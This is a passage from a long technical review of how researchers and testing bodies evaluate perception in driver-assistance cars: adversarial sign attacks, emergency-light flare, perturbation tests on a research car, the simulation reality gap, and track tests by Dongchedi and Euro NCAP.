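If a car stores every sign it detects, a single detection is enough for the sign to reach the display. An altered sign therefore has to stay hidden at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are *m* such moments and the deception works at each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

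chance of hiding a sign = *p*ᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With a 90% chance of success at each of ten moments, hiding works in about 35% of passes (0.9¹⁰), because it must succeed at all ten. Faking needs to succeed only once, so its chance of failing is one in ten billion.

The 35% figure depends on the moments being independent, an assumption that was also a problem in the calculations about missed trucks. If a pattern instead works for the whole approach or not at all, perhaps because of the angle of the sun, hiding and faking both succeed 90% of the time. Real cases probably fall between these extremes. But when hiding and faking are equally likely to work at any given moment, hiding is never easier overall, because it must work at every moment and faking only has to work once.

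Wang and colleagues turned this into a way of rescoring older experiments. They estimated the number of moments as *m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*), where *d* is the distance at which the system first detects an unaltered sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest detection that the car will store. Success rates change with distance, so they divided the approach into *n* bands of equal length and measured the share of frames in which the sign stayed hidden in each band (*f*₁ to *f*ₙ). The estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is then:

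(*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

The formula makes a large difference to RP2's score. Against the open model it was designed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, which the formula reduced to 6.6% because a car would almost certainly detect the sign at close range. The formula also reduced SIB's score from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. When the researchers tried all three methods on six other open models, it reduced the average from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the real cars.

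Rescoring can also change which attack looks more effective. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that fakes them. Against the model SIB was built for, hiding looked about three times as effective as faking when the researchers counted frames. When they included memory, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. On the six other models, the estimates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding.

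These estimates are sensitive to *t*, which nobody has measured. The cars stored a sign after one second, but the researchers did not test shorter times. They averaged their estimates over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign and about 2% if it needs half a second. The lowest values of *t* are the least convincing, because using them means treating images a twentieth of a second apart as independent. The true success rates for hiding could therefore be well above the estimates.

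The memory affects ordinary driving too. If a lorry blocks a speed-limit sign after the camera has captured it clearly once, the car can still display the limit. But if the software briefly mistakes a billboard for a sign, the error may stay in memory until the car has passed the billboard.

### Fake signs on two commercial systems

Wang and colleagues tested real cars only with attacks that hide signs, so they based their conclusion about fake signs on calculation and open models. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) then tested fake signs on two commercial systems from leading car brands. They used an image generator to produce pictures that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people don't see as one.

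The researchers drove each car past a picture ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or to the side. The pictures imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a warning sign for children crossing. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored on one pass could not be counted again on the next. Overall, the cars displayed the fake sign on 97% of passes.

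The result fits the prediction that faking is easy, but it isn't a clean test of that prediction. Ma and colleagues guarded against the possibility that the two cars had a memory, but didn't report whether they did. Their pictures may have been very effective whether or not the cars had one. The team says it doesn't yet understand why the pictures transfer so well between systems. The two studies also share authors, so no independent group has yet confirmed the finding.

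Ma and colleagues also don't mention any passes with an ordinary picture of the same size. The cars presumably don't display a 5 km/h limit for every advertisement, since drivers would complain, but a few such passes would have shown how much of the 97% was due to the special design. Ma and colleagues point out that they tried only two systems and two types of sign. They recorded what the displays showed, which doesn't establish whether either car would have braked for the false limit, and braking matters more in moving traffic.

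### How much three passes can show

The 28 combinations that failed in the study by Wang and colleagues each failed three times out of three. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an altered sign really works on a share *p* of passes, the chance of three failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

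Three failures are therefore compatible with a sign that works on up to 63% of passes. By the same reasoning, the two signs that succeeded all three times might work on as few as 37%.

Wang and colleagues argue that more passes would probably not have changed the results, because the outcomes never varied and each pass gave the car many chances to detect the sign. The consistency is some evidence for this, but a sign that works on 30% of passes would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so a few such signs could easily go unnoticed among 28 combinations.

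Combining results gives tighter limits but requires a further assumption. C1 made 18 passes with six altered signs and displayed the sign every time. If all six had the same success rate, the upper limit on that rate would be about 15%. For C3 and C4 together, with 36 passes, it would be about 8%. The results for C2 show that this assumption can be wrong, since two of its altered stop signs worked every time and the other four never did.

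Time and changing daylight limited the researchers to three passes per sign. Testing 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car, and they estimated that 30 passes per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Light strongly affects whether printed patterns work, so the extra passes would have added precision only by mixing different conditions. An indoor track with artificial light could keep the lighting constant, but it is unclear how well it would represent a road.

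The slow speed probably affected the results more than the small number of passes did. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 30 mph less than four. If the car gets one independent chance per second to detect the sign, and the pattern hides it each time with 90% probability, the sign stays hidden on about 9% of passes at 5 mph but about 68% at 30 mph. By this calculation, testing at car park speed made the cars look much harder to deceive than they would be in traffic.

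The effect of the bright sunshine is harder to guess. At dusk or in rain, a camera might capture less of the printed pattern, but it would also capture less of the sign. The tests establish that two altered signs could defeat one car's stop-sign recognition at low speed in good light. They can't show that the other cars are safe from altered signs on the road.

### Other explanations for the failures

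Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason why so few altered signs worked, but the four cars showed the opposite pattern. C1, the only car without a memory, displayed every altered sign, so a memory can't explain why the attacks on it failed. C2, the only car that the altered signs fooled, has a memory. Four cars are too few to refute the explanation, however.

A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns don't transfer. A manufacturer trains its network on data from its own cameras, so a pattern designed around YOLO v5 may not affect that network. In that case C1 needed no memory to detect the signs, and C3 and C4 may not have needed theirs.

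C2's weakness would still be puzzling, especially as the same car recognised all the altered speed limits. The researchers guess that the manufacturer may have reduced false alarms, perhaps by raising the detection threshold, which would also make a sign easier to hide. They also suggest that it may be slow to adopt newer network designs, leaving its software easier to fool than current research models, or that it may have set different accuracy requirements for different types of sign. The tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

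A tester could separate poor transfer from memory by parking C3 at various distances from an altered sign, revealing the sign for one second each time, and then checking whether the car had stored it. If C3 detected the sign at every distance, the pattern had no effect on it. If C3 detected the sign only at some distances, the pattern worked at the others, and the car's memory made up for the missed detections.

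The rebuilt methods are another possible cause. They performed well on open models, but small differences from the originals might matter on a car. Data from sources other than the camera is less likely to have helped the cars. Maps could not have included the signs, and Wang and colleagues found no indication in manuals or on official websites that the brands they tested use anything else to recognise signs.

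### Anonymous cars and disclosure to manufacturers

Wang and colleagues name five models (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) and state that one is a decoy they never tested. An owner of one of these cars can't tell whether it is the decoy or C2, the car with the weakness.

The decoy also affects their claim about how widely the results apply. They estimate that the tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, based on the sales of all five brands. Without the decoy, the share is between about 19% and 30%, depending on the decoy's brand. Even that is generous, because it assumes that one model represents every car its brand sold. Toyota alone sold nearly 1.9 million cars that year, and they may not all have had the same camera or software.

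The anonymity was part of an agreement with the manufacturers. Security researchers generally tell a company about a weakness before they publish it, so that the company has time to respond, a practice called responsible disclosure. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars. Ma and colleagues also hid anything in their photographs that could identify the brands, for the same reason. In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues did name the product they had tested. They had sent their findings to Mobileye and Tesla and were still waiting for a reply when they wrote the paper.

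There is a good case for keeping the name secret at first. If the researchers had identified C2 immediately, anyone who wanted to cause trouble at a junction would have known which car to target. Researchers who depend on borrowed or rented cars may also find it easier to continue their work if manufacturers don't see them as opponents.

But if the cars are never named, an independent team can't repeat the test on C2 or find out whether a software update has removed the weakness. Buyers can't take the weakness into account either. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often name the product after a fixed delay. This would probably work for cars too, if the delay were long enough for the manufacturer to fix the software and update cars already on the road.

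The manufacturers' replies could be as valuable as the names. C2's maker could look up the confidence scores for the two altered stop signs and explain why the signs disappeared. It could also confirm whether the car stores sign positions and how long a detection has to last. Wang and colleagues report telling the company about the problem, but they include no explanation from the company and don't say whether it changed the software.

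## Experiments on substitute models, simulators and research cars

Substitute models, simulators and research cars give researchers much of the access that manufacturers refuse. Black-box tests on production cars can take hours, and they don't reveal confidence scores. In that time, a researcher can run an open detector on thousands of images and see every confidence score. In a simulator, a researcher can repeat a crash without hurting anyone, and a research car lets engineers feed altered sensor data into the software while the car is driving.

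Results from a substitute model, a simulator or a research car apply to a car on sale only under certain conditions. Inputs that fool a substitute model must also fool the commercial car's secret detector. A simulator's images and physics must be close enough to the real ones that the car would do the same thing on a road. A research car has real sensors and drives on real roads, but its software must react to trouble as commercial software does. Researchers can't take any of this for granted. In the car park tests by Wang and colleagues, patterns that had worked well on open models mostly failed on production cars.

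### Emergency lights at night

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used substitute models to look for a technical cause of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was already known to be a primary cause, but the researchers found no published explanation of why the cars hadn't reacted.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked Honda Civic fitted with blue and red emergency lights, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran every frame through four public detectors: YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. The confidence score for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 for at least three of the detectors. SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them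 on. Even at the threshold of 0.20 used in the NIST experiments, the software would have discarded the detection in the second frame.

The flashing almost certainly caused the swings. When the researchers filmed a blue emergency light with another camera, the scores from all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamp showed that it flashed at the same rate. Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to flare, light scattered inside the lens that changes the car's colours in the image. They saw similar swings in footage from a second car's driver-assistance camera, five aftermarket cameras and a phone.

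The drop in scores depended on the lamp. With a blue lamp, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but with a red and blue lamp, a fifth of the scores were below 0.4. Daylight largely removed the effect. In a test from five metres away, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. Even 0.59 is well above the NIST threshold, so the lights don't always make a detector miss the car.

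A tracker might keep following an object through the dips. Feldman and colleagues added three public trackers to Faster R-CNN and concluded that none compensated for the lost detections. This is the least convincing of their results, because they plotted the trackers' confidence scores, and a tracker can keep an object on its list while the score dips. At 1.3 flashes a second, a whole cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, and the tracker that Salay and colleagues described would keep a car on its list for slightly longer than that.

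All four detectors had learned from the same public collection of images, COCO, so their similar results may reflect a shared gap in training rather than a weakness that any detector, including Tesla's, would have. Feldman and colleagues found support for this explanation when they added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 night-time images and retrained three detectors on a dataset that included them. On real videos of emergency vehicles, Faster R-CNN's average confidence score rose from 0.63 to 0.80, although SSD's fell from 0.49 to 0.40. A carmaker that trained its detector on plenty of night footage of fire engines may have removed the weakness without noticing it.

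Feldman and colleagues say that they had no access to Tesla's detector and that someone still has to check whether their findings transfer to it. On a question-and-answer page about an earlier version of the study, Feldman, Shams and colleagues answer "We do not know" when asked whether the effect caused the 16 crashes. They note that Teslas combined camera data with data from other sensors, such as radar, and they can't explain why the radar didn't prevent the crashes. The study therefore establishes a possible cause, and the official crash investigations are a better guide to the actual causes.

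The researchers sent their findings to NHTSA and the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This confirms that the problem exists on real roads, but the agency didn't name the products or the mechanism. Tesla thanked the researchers and said that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program", which rewards people who report security flaws. But a parked fire engine with its lights on isn't an attack, and Tesla didn't say whether its detector has the weakness.

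### From recorded data to a moving car

Feldman and colleagues measured confidence scores, so they couldn't observe whether a car would have braked. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared the effect of a disturbance on recorded data with its effect on a car on the road in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They collected 41 ways of degrading camera images, such as blur, glare and snow, and 31 ways of degrading lidar data, such as fog, noise and missing beams. They tested them on a Volkswagen Passat that could be driven by either of two systems. One was an end-to-end network that turns camera images into steering commands, and the other was a modular system that groups lidar points into objects and plans a path around them.

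The researchers ran the tests in three stages. First, they applied each disturbance to a two-minute recording of an ordinary drive and measured how much each model's output changed. They measured the error in the camera network's steering command and the lidar system's retention, the share of its original detections that remained under the disturbance. Next, they replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to find out which disturbances ran fast enough for live use. Finally, they fed those disturbances into the sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. They started with the strongest version of each disturbance and tried weaker ones only after a failure.

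The camera network's results for seven of the disturbances show that the first and last levels are only loosely related. The researchers report steering error as a mean square. The table gives its square root, in degrees of steering-wheel rotation, at the disturbance strength that produced the largest error.

| Camera disturbance | Steering error on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
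| Snowflakes | 138° | Too erratic to start, except at the lowest strength |
| False colours | 101° | Collision at the three highest strengths |
| Raindrops | 79° | Completed the route at full strength |
| Histogram equalisation (evened-out brightness) | 65° | Completed the route at full strength |
| JPEG compression | 49° | Oversteered at the three highest strengths |
| Pixelation | 36° | Oversteered at full strength |
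| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges and fine detail) | 18° | Collision at full strength |

The offline test correctly identified snowflakes and false colours as dangerous, but its ranking of the other disturbances did not match the driving results. Raindrops caused more than four times the steering error of the high-pass filter, yet the car completed the route with raindrops and collided 96% of the way along it when the filter was applied. An engineer who tested only the disturbances with the largest offline errors would have missed that collision.

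The lidar results include pairs of disturbances with almost the same offline score and opposite results on the road.

| Lidar disturbance | Lowest retention on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer laser beams | 64.6% | Collision at two of three strengths |
| Random thinning of points | 64.7% | Completed the route at full strength |
| Impulse noise | 94.7% | Failure at all three strengths |
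| Patches missing from individual objects | 94.9% | Completed the route at full strength |

Retention is an average over a recording, so it doesn't show when the missed detections occur. During the drives, the researchers saw parked vehicles briefly vanish from the system's output. In the runs that the car completed, the system detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of cases, so these gaps hardly affected the average. But the gaps could stop the planner from settling on a path. Piazzoni and colleagues had found something similar in simulation, where the length of the gaps mattered more than the detection rate.

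Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the rankings across all the disturbances that ran fast enough, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between offline error and failure on the road was 0.56 for the camera and 0.40 for lidar. An offline test is therefore better than guessing, but not by enough to decide which disturbances are safe to ignore. Two of the five worst lidar settings offline were also among the five worst on the road, but none of the five worst camera settings were.

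That last result is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers list only one outcome for each strength of each disturbance, so a setting's failure rate on the road can only be 0% or 100%. Many more than five camera settings failed, which makes the choice of the "worst five" largely arbitrary. A single success is also weak evidence. By the formula used for the three passes in the car park, one completed run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

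### Digital weather and real weather

The car's success with the digital raindrops may have been luck. The researchers later tested the same network in real weather on a longer stretch of the street. With real raindrops, it failed in all three runs, after completing between 35% and 61% of the route. The comparison isn't exact, because the route and the day were different, but it suggests that even a live test on a real car can give false reassurance if the disturbance is artificial.

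For lidar, the choice of artificial weather depended partly on computing time. The system needs to process a scan within 0.2 seconds, and one detailed snow simulation took an average of 36 seconds per scan. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore wrote faster approximations, in which a point at distance *d* survives with a probability that falls with distance:

chance of survival = e^(−α*d*)

The value of α sets the strength of the weather. If α is 0.01 per metre, 61% of the points survive at 50 metres and 37% at 100 metres. The approximation also adds false points close to the car, like those caused by reflections from droplets.

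The fast version of fog left 77% of the original detections on average, while two detailed fog models left 88% and 95%. The researchers could use only the fast version on the road, and the car collided at every fog strength. Because this version also removed the most detections, those collisions don't establish what the car would do in real fog.

The digital disturbances were too crude to predict how a car would behave in rain, but training on them helped to make the camera network more robust. The researchers retrained the network on a mixture of clean and disturbed images, then drove the car with each version on wet ground, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with raindrops. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, and the original completed one.

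These results come from one car on one street, and the camera network was trained on that same street in a different season. The network follows a simple design from 2016, and the lidar system finds objects by geometric grouping instead of with a neural network. A commercial system would probably fail under different disturbances. The mismatch between offline scores and driving is more likely to appear in commercial systems too, because every car has a feedback loop in which small errors can add up or cancel out.

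### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator includes that feedback loop, but it replaces the road, the sensors and the physics with models of them. Engineers call the difference between these models and reality the reality gap. If the simulator is easier than real driving, a system can pass tests that it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence. If the simulator is harder, or unrealistic in some other way, engineers can spend time on failures that would never happen on the road.

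Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies of this gap published since 2018. Of these, 56 aimed only to measure the gap, 76 measured it and tried to reduce it, and 103 focused on reducing it. Most studies checked their results, usually by comparing matched simulated and real data or by comparing how well a driving system or one of its parts performed with each. Sixteen had no substantive evaluation.

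The studies most often measured sensor data or perception results (107 studies), followed by driving behaviour such as speed or path (96). Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. This matters because a difference in one measure may not affect the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey that a more realistic image can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail if the car is close to its braking limit. Three studies covered sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, but they did not necessarily trace how a difference in sensor data led to a difference in safety outcomes.

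Very little of this research concerns software that outsiders can't inspect. Of the 37 studies that tested a complete driving system, only one used a system whose architecture was undisclosed. Anyone testing a car on sale normally faces that limitation. Manufacturers may have better comparisons because they have both the software and the cars, but we can't tell from the survey, which left out unpublished industrial work.

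In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested flat pictures on a road surface that look like solid objects from the position of an approaching camera. They ran four open detectors in CARLA, a widely used open driving simulator, and used other simulation software to model how false warnings would spread between connected vehicles. At every speed from 20 to 50 mph, the share of frames in which a detector confidently mistook the picture for an object reached 100% by the time the car was seven metres away.

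The results varied more between detectors than between types of weather. At distances of three to nine metres, the average success rate was 71% in sunshine and 56% in rain. It was 71% with Faster R-CNN and 27% with RetinaNet, which was also weaker at detecting ordinary objects. An owner whose car uses a different detector can't tell which of these figures is closer to the rate for their car.

Shuvo and Hossain conclude that the illusion would leave a car too little time to react safely, because at 30 to 40 mph it starts to work only 0.4 to 0.6 seconds before the car reaches it. This is dangerous only if the car brakes hard for an object that appeared a fraction of a second earlier. A tracker may wait for several consistent frames before reporting a new object, and lidar would measure a flat road. The illusion could also weaken as the paint wears, or if a real camera sits slightly higher or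 lower than the simulated one.

Experiments on real cars don't settle whether the illusion is dangerous either. A Tesla Model X slowed for a flat projection of a pedestrian, which makes it plausible that the illusion would work, but most of the altered signs failed to transfer to real cars. Settling the question would require testing the illusion itself on a real car.

### From a stand-in to a car on sale

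The most direct way to justify using a substitute is to run the same cases on it and on the product, then count how often the results match. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of such paired runs that separately report cases that pass in simulation but fail in reality, and cases that do the reverse.

A single agreement rate isn't enough to judge a simulator. Suppose a car fails in four of 100 scenes. A simulator that never predicts a failure agrees with the car in 96 scenes but misses all four failures. Another simulator predicts all four but also raises 16 false alarms, so it agrees in only 84 scenes. The second is far more useful for finding dangerous situations.

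Four failures are too few to establish even that. If the second simulator missed half of all failures, it would still predict four out of four about 6% of the time. Testers therefore need many scenes in which the real car fails, which are best found near the limit of what it can handle. Agreement between the simulator and the car on those scenes would support predictions about similar scenes, but not about different kinds of hazard. An update to the car's software could end that agreement.

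Outsiders could begin testing the emergency-light weakness without a simulator. They could park a production car behind a vehicle with flashing lights at night, switch the lights on and off, and watch whether the vehicle stays on the car's dashboard display. If it vanished in time with the flashes, the weakness would very probably have transferred to the production car. If it stayed, the display might be smoothing over gaps in detection, and the testers would have to drive towards a soft dummy vehicle to see whether the car braked.

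Tesla could find out more with less effort by running the footage from the Model 3 through its own detector and publishing the share of frames in which the Honda's score fell below the detection threshold, with the lights on and off. Feldman and colleagues ask the industry for this kind of check. Given the Passat results, a good score on recorded footage shouldn't count as proof that the car would brake, so Tesla would also have to repeat the test with a moving car. If it declined, NHTSA could order it to provide the results, along with the software version and the threshold, as the agency already did with the technical basis for the Cybercab's certification.

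## Track and closed-road tests by consumer and media organisations

Organisations that test cars for buyers routinely drive production cars towards soft dummies on a track or closed road, with driver assistance switched on, and record whether the car stops, swerves or hits something. This tests everything from the sensors to the brakes. The testers also know how many times each car faced the hazard, a number that crash reports don't include.

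### How a staged-hazard test works

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), backed by several governments, motoring clubs and insurers, publishes its method. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) describes tests in which a car approaches a soft target that imitates another car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The target may be standing still, moving slowly or braking. In a "cut-in", a vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the test car. In a "cut-out", the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary target.

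Small differences in timing can decide the result. Testers measure timing as time to collision, the number of seconds before impact if nothing changes speed. Euro NCAP runs the cut-out at three seconds and, in a harder version, at two. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 39 metres in two seconds. It needs about 26 of those metres to brake to a stop on dry asphalt, according to the formula Vassilev and colleagues used. That leaves 13 metres, or two thirds of a second, to detect the target and start braking. If the lead vehicle moves away one second earlier, the car has about 1.7 seconds, two and a half times as long.

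The driver switches the system on, holds the wheel if the system requires it, and otherwise leaves the steering and pedals alone until the car stops or hits the target. Touching the brake usually switches the system off, and pressing the accelerator can override automatic braking.

Some testers score each run as pass or fail, while others give partial credit. For car and motorcycle targets, Euro NCAP's collision-avoidance test gives one point for each speed at which the tested car avoids the target and half a point if it cuts the impact speed by more than 30 km/h. A car that hits the target can earn another quarter point by warning the driver more than 1.5 seconds before impact.

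Euro NCAP repeats one steering manoeuvre three times and averages the results, but scores collision avoidance one speed at a time. Success at several neighbouring speeds is some evidence that the result wasn't luck, but it isn't conclusive, because Li and colleagues found that most of the open autopilots they tested could pass a critical test and still fail a less critical one.

The tests usually take place in conditions that are easy for the sensors. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), from the equivalent programme in Southeast Asia, requires a flat, dry road with good grip and nothing nearby that could interfere with the sensors. These conditions make it easier to compare cars, but they exclude the fog and low sun that degraded detection most in the NIST experiments.

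### The Dongchedi test

In July 2025, Dongchedi, a Chinese car platform owned by ByteDance, published a much less orderly test, made with help from the state broadcaster CCTV. Dongchedi closed a motorway and exposed 36 car models to six hazards. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* explains that some carmakers limit their systems to public roads, so those systems can't be tested on a track. Dongchedi then put 26 of the cars through nine urban scenarios.

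Bridging News and Electrek reported some of the motorway results, and Supercar Blondie's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars* described the first two scenarios.

| Motorway hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car, with traffic on the left | 86% of cars failed |
| Construction zone in the car's lane | Seven cars passed, including the Tesla Model 3 |
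| Construction zone at night, with a truck partly in the open lane | 47% of cars passed |
| Unlit car across two lanes at night | Many cars failed |
| Vehicle joins the motorway and cuts across into the car's lane | The Model 3 passed; Dongchedi ran a reduced field |
| Boar crosses the road | Only the Tesla Model X avoided it |

Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six motorway scenarios, more than any other car. Several rivals with lidar did much worse. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that the Denza Z9GT and the Aito M9 each failed three and the Xiaomi SU7 passed only one. The Teslas used only cameras, but neither test included heavy rain or fog, so the results don't show whether cameras are enough.

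In the urban test, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and the Model 3 passed five, fewer than several other cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*, the average results for Avatr and Aito were about as good as Tesla's. Eleven of the 26 cars hit a dummy of a child running into the road.

### What the "216 crashes" were

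Electrek's headline on the motorway test gave the result as "36 cars, 216 crashes". The 216 is 36 cars multiplied by six hazards, but not every car faced every hazard. China EV Home's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* reports 183 motorway runs, of which 44 were passes, which leaves 139 failures. The headline therefore overstated the number of crashes, and Electrek conceded that the figure might be "a little poetic license".

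The published pass rate of 24% probably overstates how well the cars did overall, because it excludes the 33 missing runs. Some cars were too damaged to continue, and in some of the harder scenarios Dongchedi ran only the best car from each brand. If the missing runs had all been failures, the rate would have been 20%.

The cars passed 103 of the 233 urban runs (44%), but not all the failures were crashes. In one urban scenario, every car avoided a broken-down vehicle at a roundabout, but the Model 3 still failed. In another, six cars kept circling the roundabout without turning off.

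A crash does not prove that the car failed to detect the object. Electrek reports that the Model 3 recognised the boar but didn't slow down enough. The Xiaomi SU7 signalled emergency braking for the stopped car, released the brakes, applied them again and hit the car. Many cars tried to swerve first and lost the time they needed to brake. In these cases the perception system had probably detected something, and the fault lay at least partly in what the car did next. The Leapmotor C10, which has lidar, drove into the back of a truck at night. The video alone doesn't show whether its software failed to detect the truck or detected it and ignored it.

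### Objections and replies

Critics complained that speed and following distance differed between cars. The test may still have been fair, because a system that follows too closely has less time to react, and Dongchedi's driver often remarked on how close the cars were. But drivers can usually choose the speed and the gap. If the testers chose different settings for different cars, the results partly reflect those choices. A table of the speed, gap setting and time to collision for each run would help show whether the comparison was fair.

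Others alleged that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardised conditions, with one attempt per scenario. That doesn't quite match Electrek's account, which says the Model 3 entered a bicycle lane at a roundabout and took the correct route on a second try. Electrek doesn't list that scenario among the car's failures. It may be reasonable to allow a second attempt when a car takes the wrong route, but the same rule should apply to every car.

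Electrek also said the two Teslas may have had different software versions, but doubted that this would explain much. Without the version numbers, nobody can check whether a later update changed the result.

Some bloggers called the scenarios too extreme. The boar may be unusual, but the scenario in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car is close to Euro NCAP's cut-out test. In that scenario, 86% of the cars failed.

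Dongchedi said it meant to educate drivers, not to rank brands, and that the results applied only to the scenarios tested. KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests* reports that on 24 July Dongchedi said people had misused the videos to spread false claims. CCTV's news channel initially described the test as a joint project but later edited its social media post to credit only Dongchedi.

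Carmakers' responses depended a good deal on their results. Elon Musk announced that Tesla had achieved "the top results" in China without local training data, although Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president there, said rankings were not the focus. An executive at GAC Toyota pointed out that its bZ3X had passed seven of the nine urban scenarios. The alliance of brands that use Huawei's technology declined to comment. An executive at Voyah, which had no car in the test, said the whole industry struggled to recognise unusual obstacles and asked for mandatory safety standards. None of these companies explained why a particular car had failed, although their driving logs might have shown the reason.

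### How much was luck

Each car ran each scenario only once, so it is hard to tell whether a failure reflects a weak system or bad luck. The top-range Aito M9 had trouble at the night-time construction site with the truck, while the cheaper M7 passed. The Model X drove into the daytime construction zone that the Model 3 handled, and the Model 3 hit the boar that the Model X avoided.

Suppose two identical cars running the same software each have an 80% chance of passing any one of six scenarios. The chance that they get the same result in a given scenario is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The chance that they match in all six is 0.68⁶, or about 10%, so their results would differ in at least one scenario about nine times out of ten.

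Luck is a much poorer explanation for Tesla's lead on the motorway. If every car had a 24% chance of passing each scenario, a car would pass at least five of the six only about once in 260 tests. Two of the 36 cars did, both Teslas. The calculation is rough because the scenarios weren't equally difficult, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The order of the cars in the middle of the table deserves much less confidence.

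Ten runs per scenario would give a much better idea of how consistent each car was, but they would require up to 2,160 motorway runs and many drivers and dummy cars.

### What Euro NCAP's assistance grades measure

Euro NCAP assesses driver assistance separately from its five-star safety rating. Its assistance grades combine two scores. Safety Backup covers what the car does in an emergency, while Assistance Competence covers how well the car helps in normal driving and keeps the driver involved. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives these results for nine cars:

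| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85% | 92% | Very good |
| Toyota bZ4X | 83% | 89% | Very good |
| Renault 5 | 73% | 92% | Very good |
| Kia EV3 | 74% | 88% | Very good |
| Xpeng G9 | 71% | 71% | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62% | 79% | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62% | 72% | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65% | 62% | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30% | 94% | Moderate |

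The Model S had the highest Safety Backup score of the nine cars and the MG ZS the lowest, yet both received the same grade. Tesla lost points because Euro NCAP considered the name Autopilot and the advertising misleading. The Model S also resisted when the driver tried to steer, and switched the assistance off if the driver succeeded. These faults can cause accidents, but none shows that the car failed to detect an object.

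Under the 2026 protocol, Euro NCAP scores the car's assistance and its efforts to engage the driver separately, and the lower of the two becomes the Assistance Competence score. A car with excellent detection and poor driver monitoring therefore gets little credit for the detection. The system's name is worth ten of the 100 points for driver engagement. A maker gets all ten for including a word such as "assist", none for "auto" or "pilot", and five for a name with neither kind of word. Using the lower score makes sense if drivers pay less attention when assistance is better, but it makes the grade a poor measure of perception.

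Even the Safety Backup score only partly measures perception. A quarter of its points concern a driver who is asleep or unresponsive, and another quarter depend mainly on keeping the car in its lane. Roughly 70 of the whole assessment's 200 points depend on how the car responds to other road users.

Another quarter of the Safety Backup points come from a test of whether the car notices that a sensor is blocked. Testers cover each sensor in turn, and for cameras and lidar they also cover half of the view. A car loses points if its assistance still works with a blocked sensor, unless the maker can back up a claim that the blockage has no effect. This checks for only one kind of silent failure, since the detector can also miss a truck when the sensor is clean.

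### Speed signs on real roads

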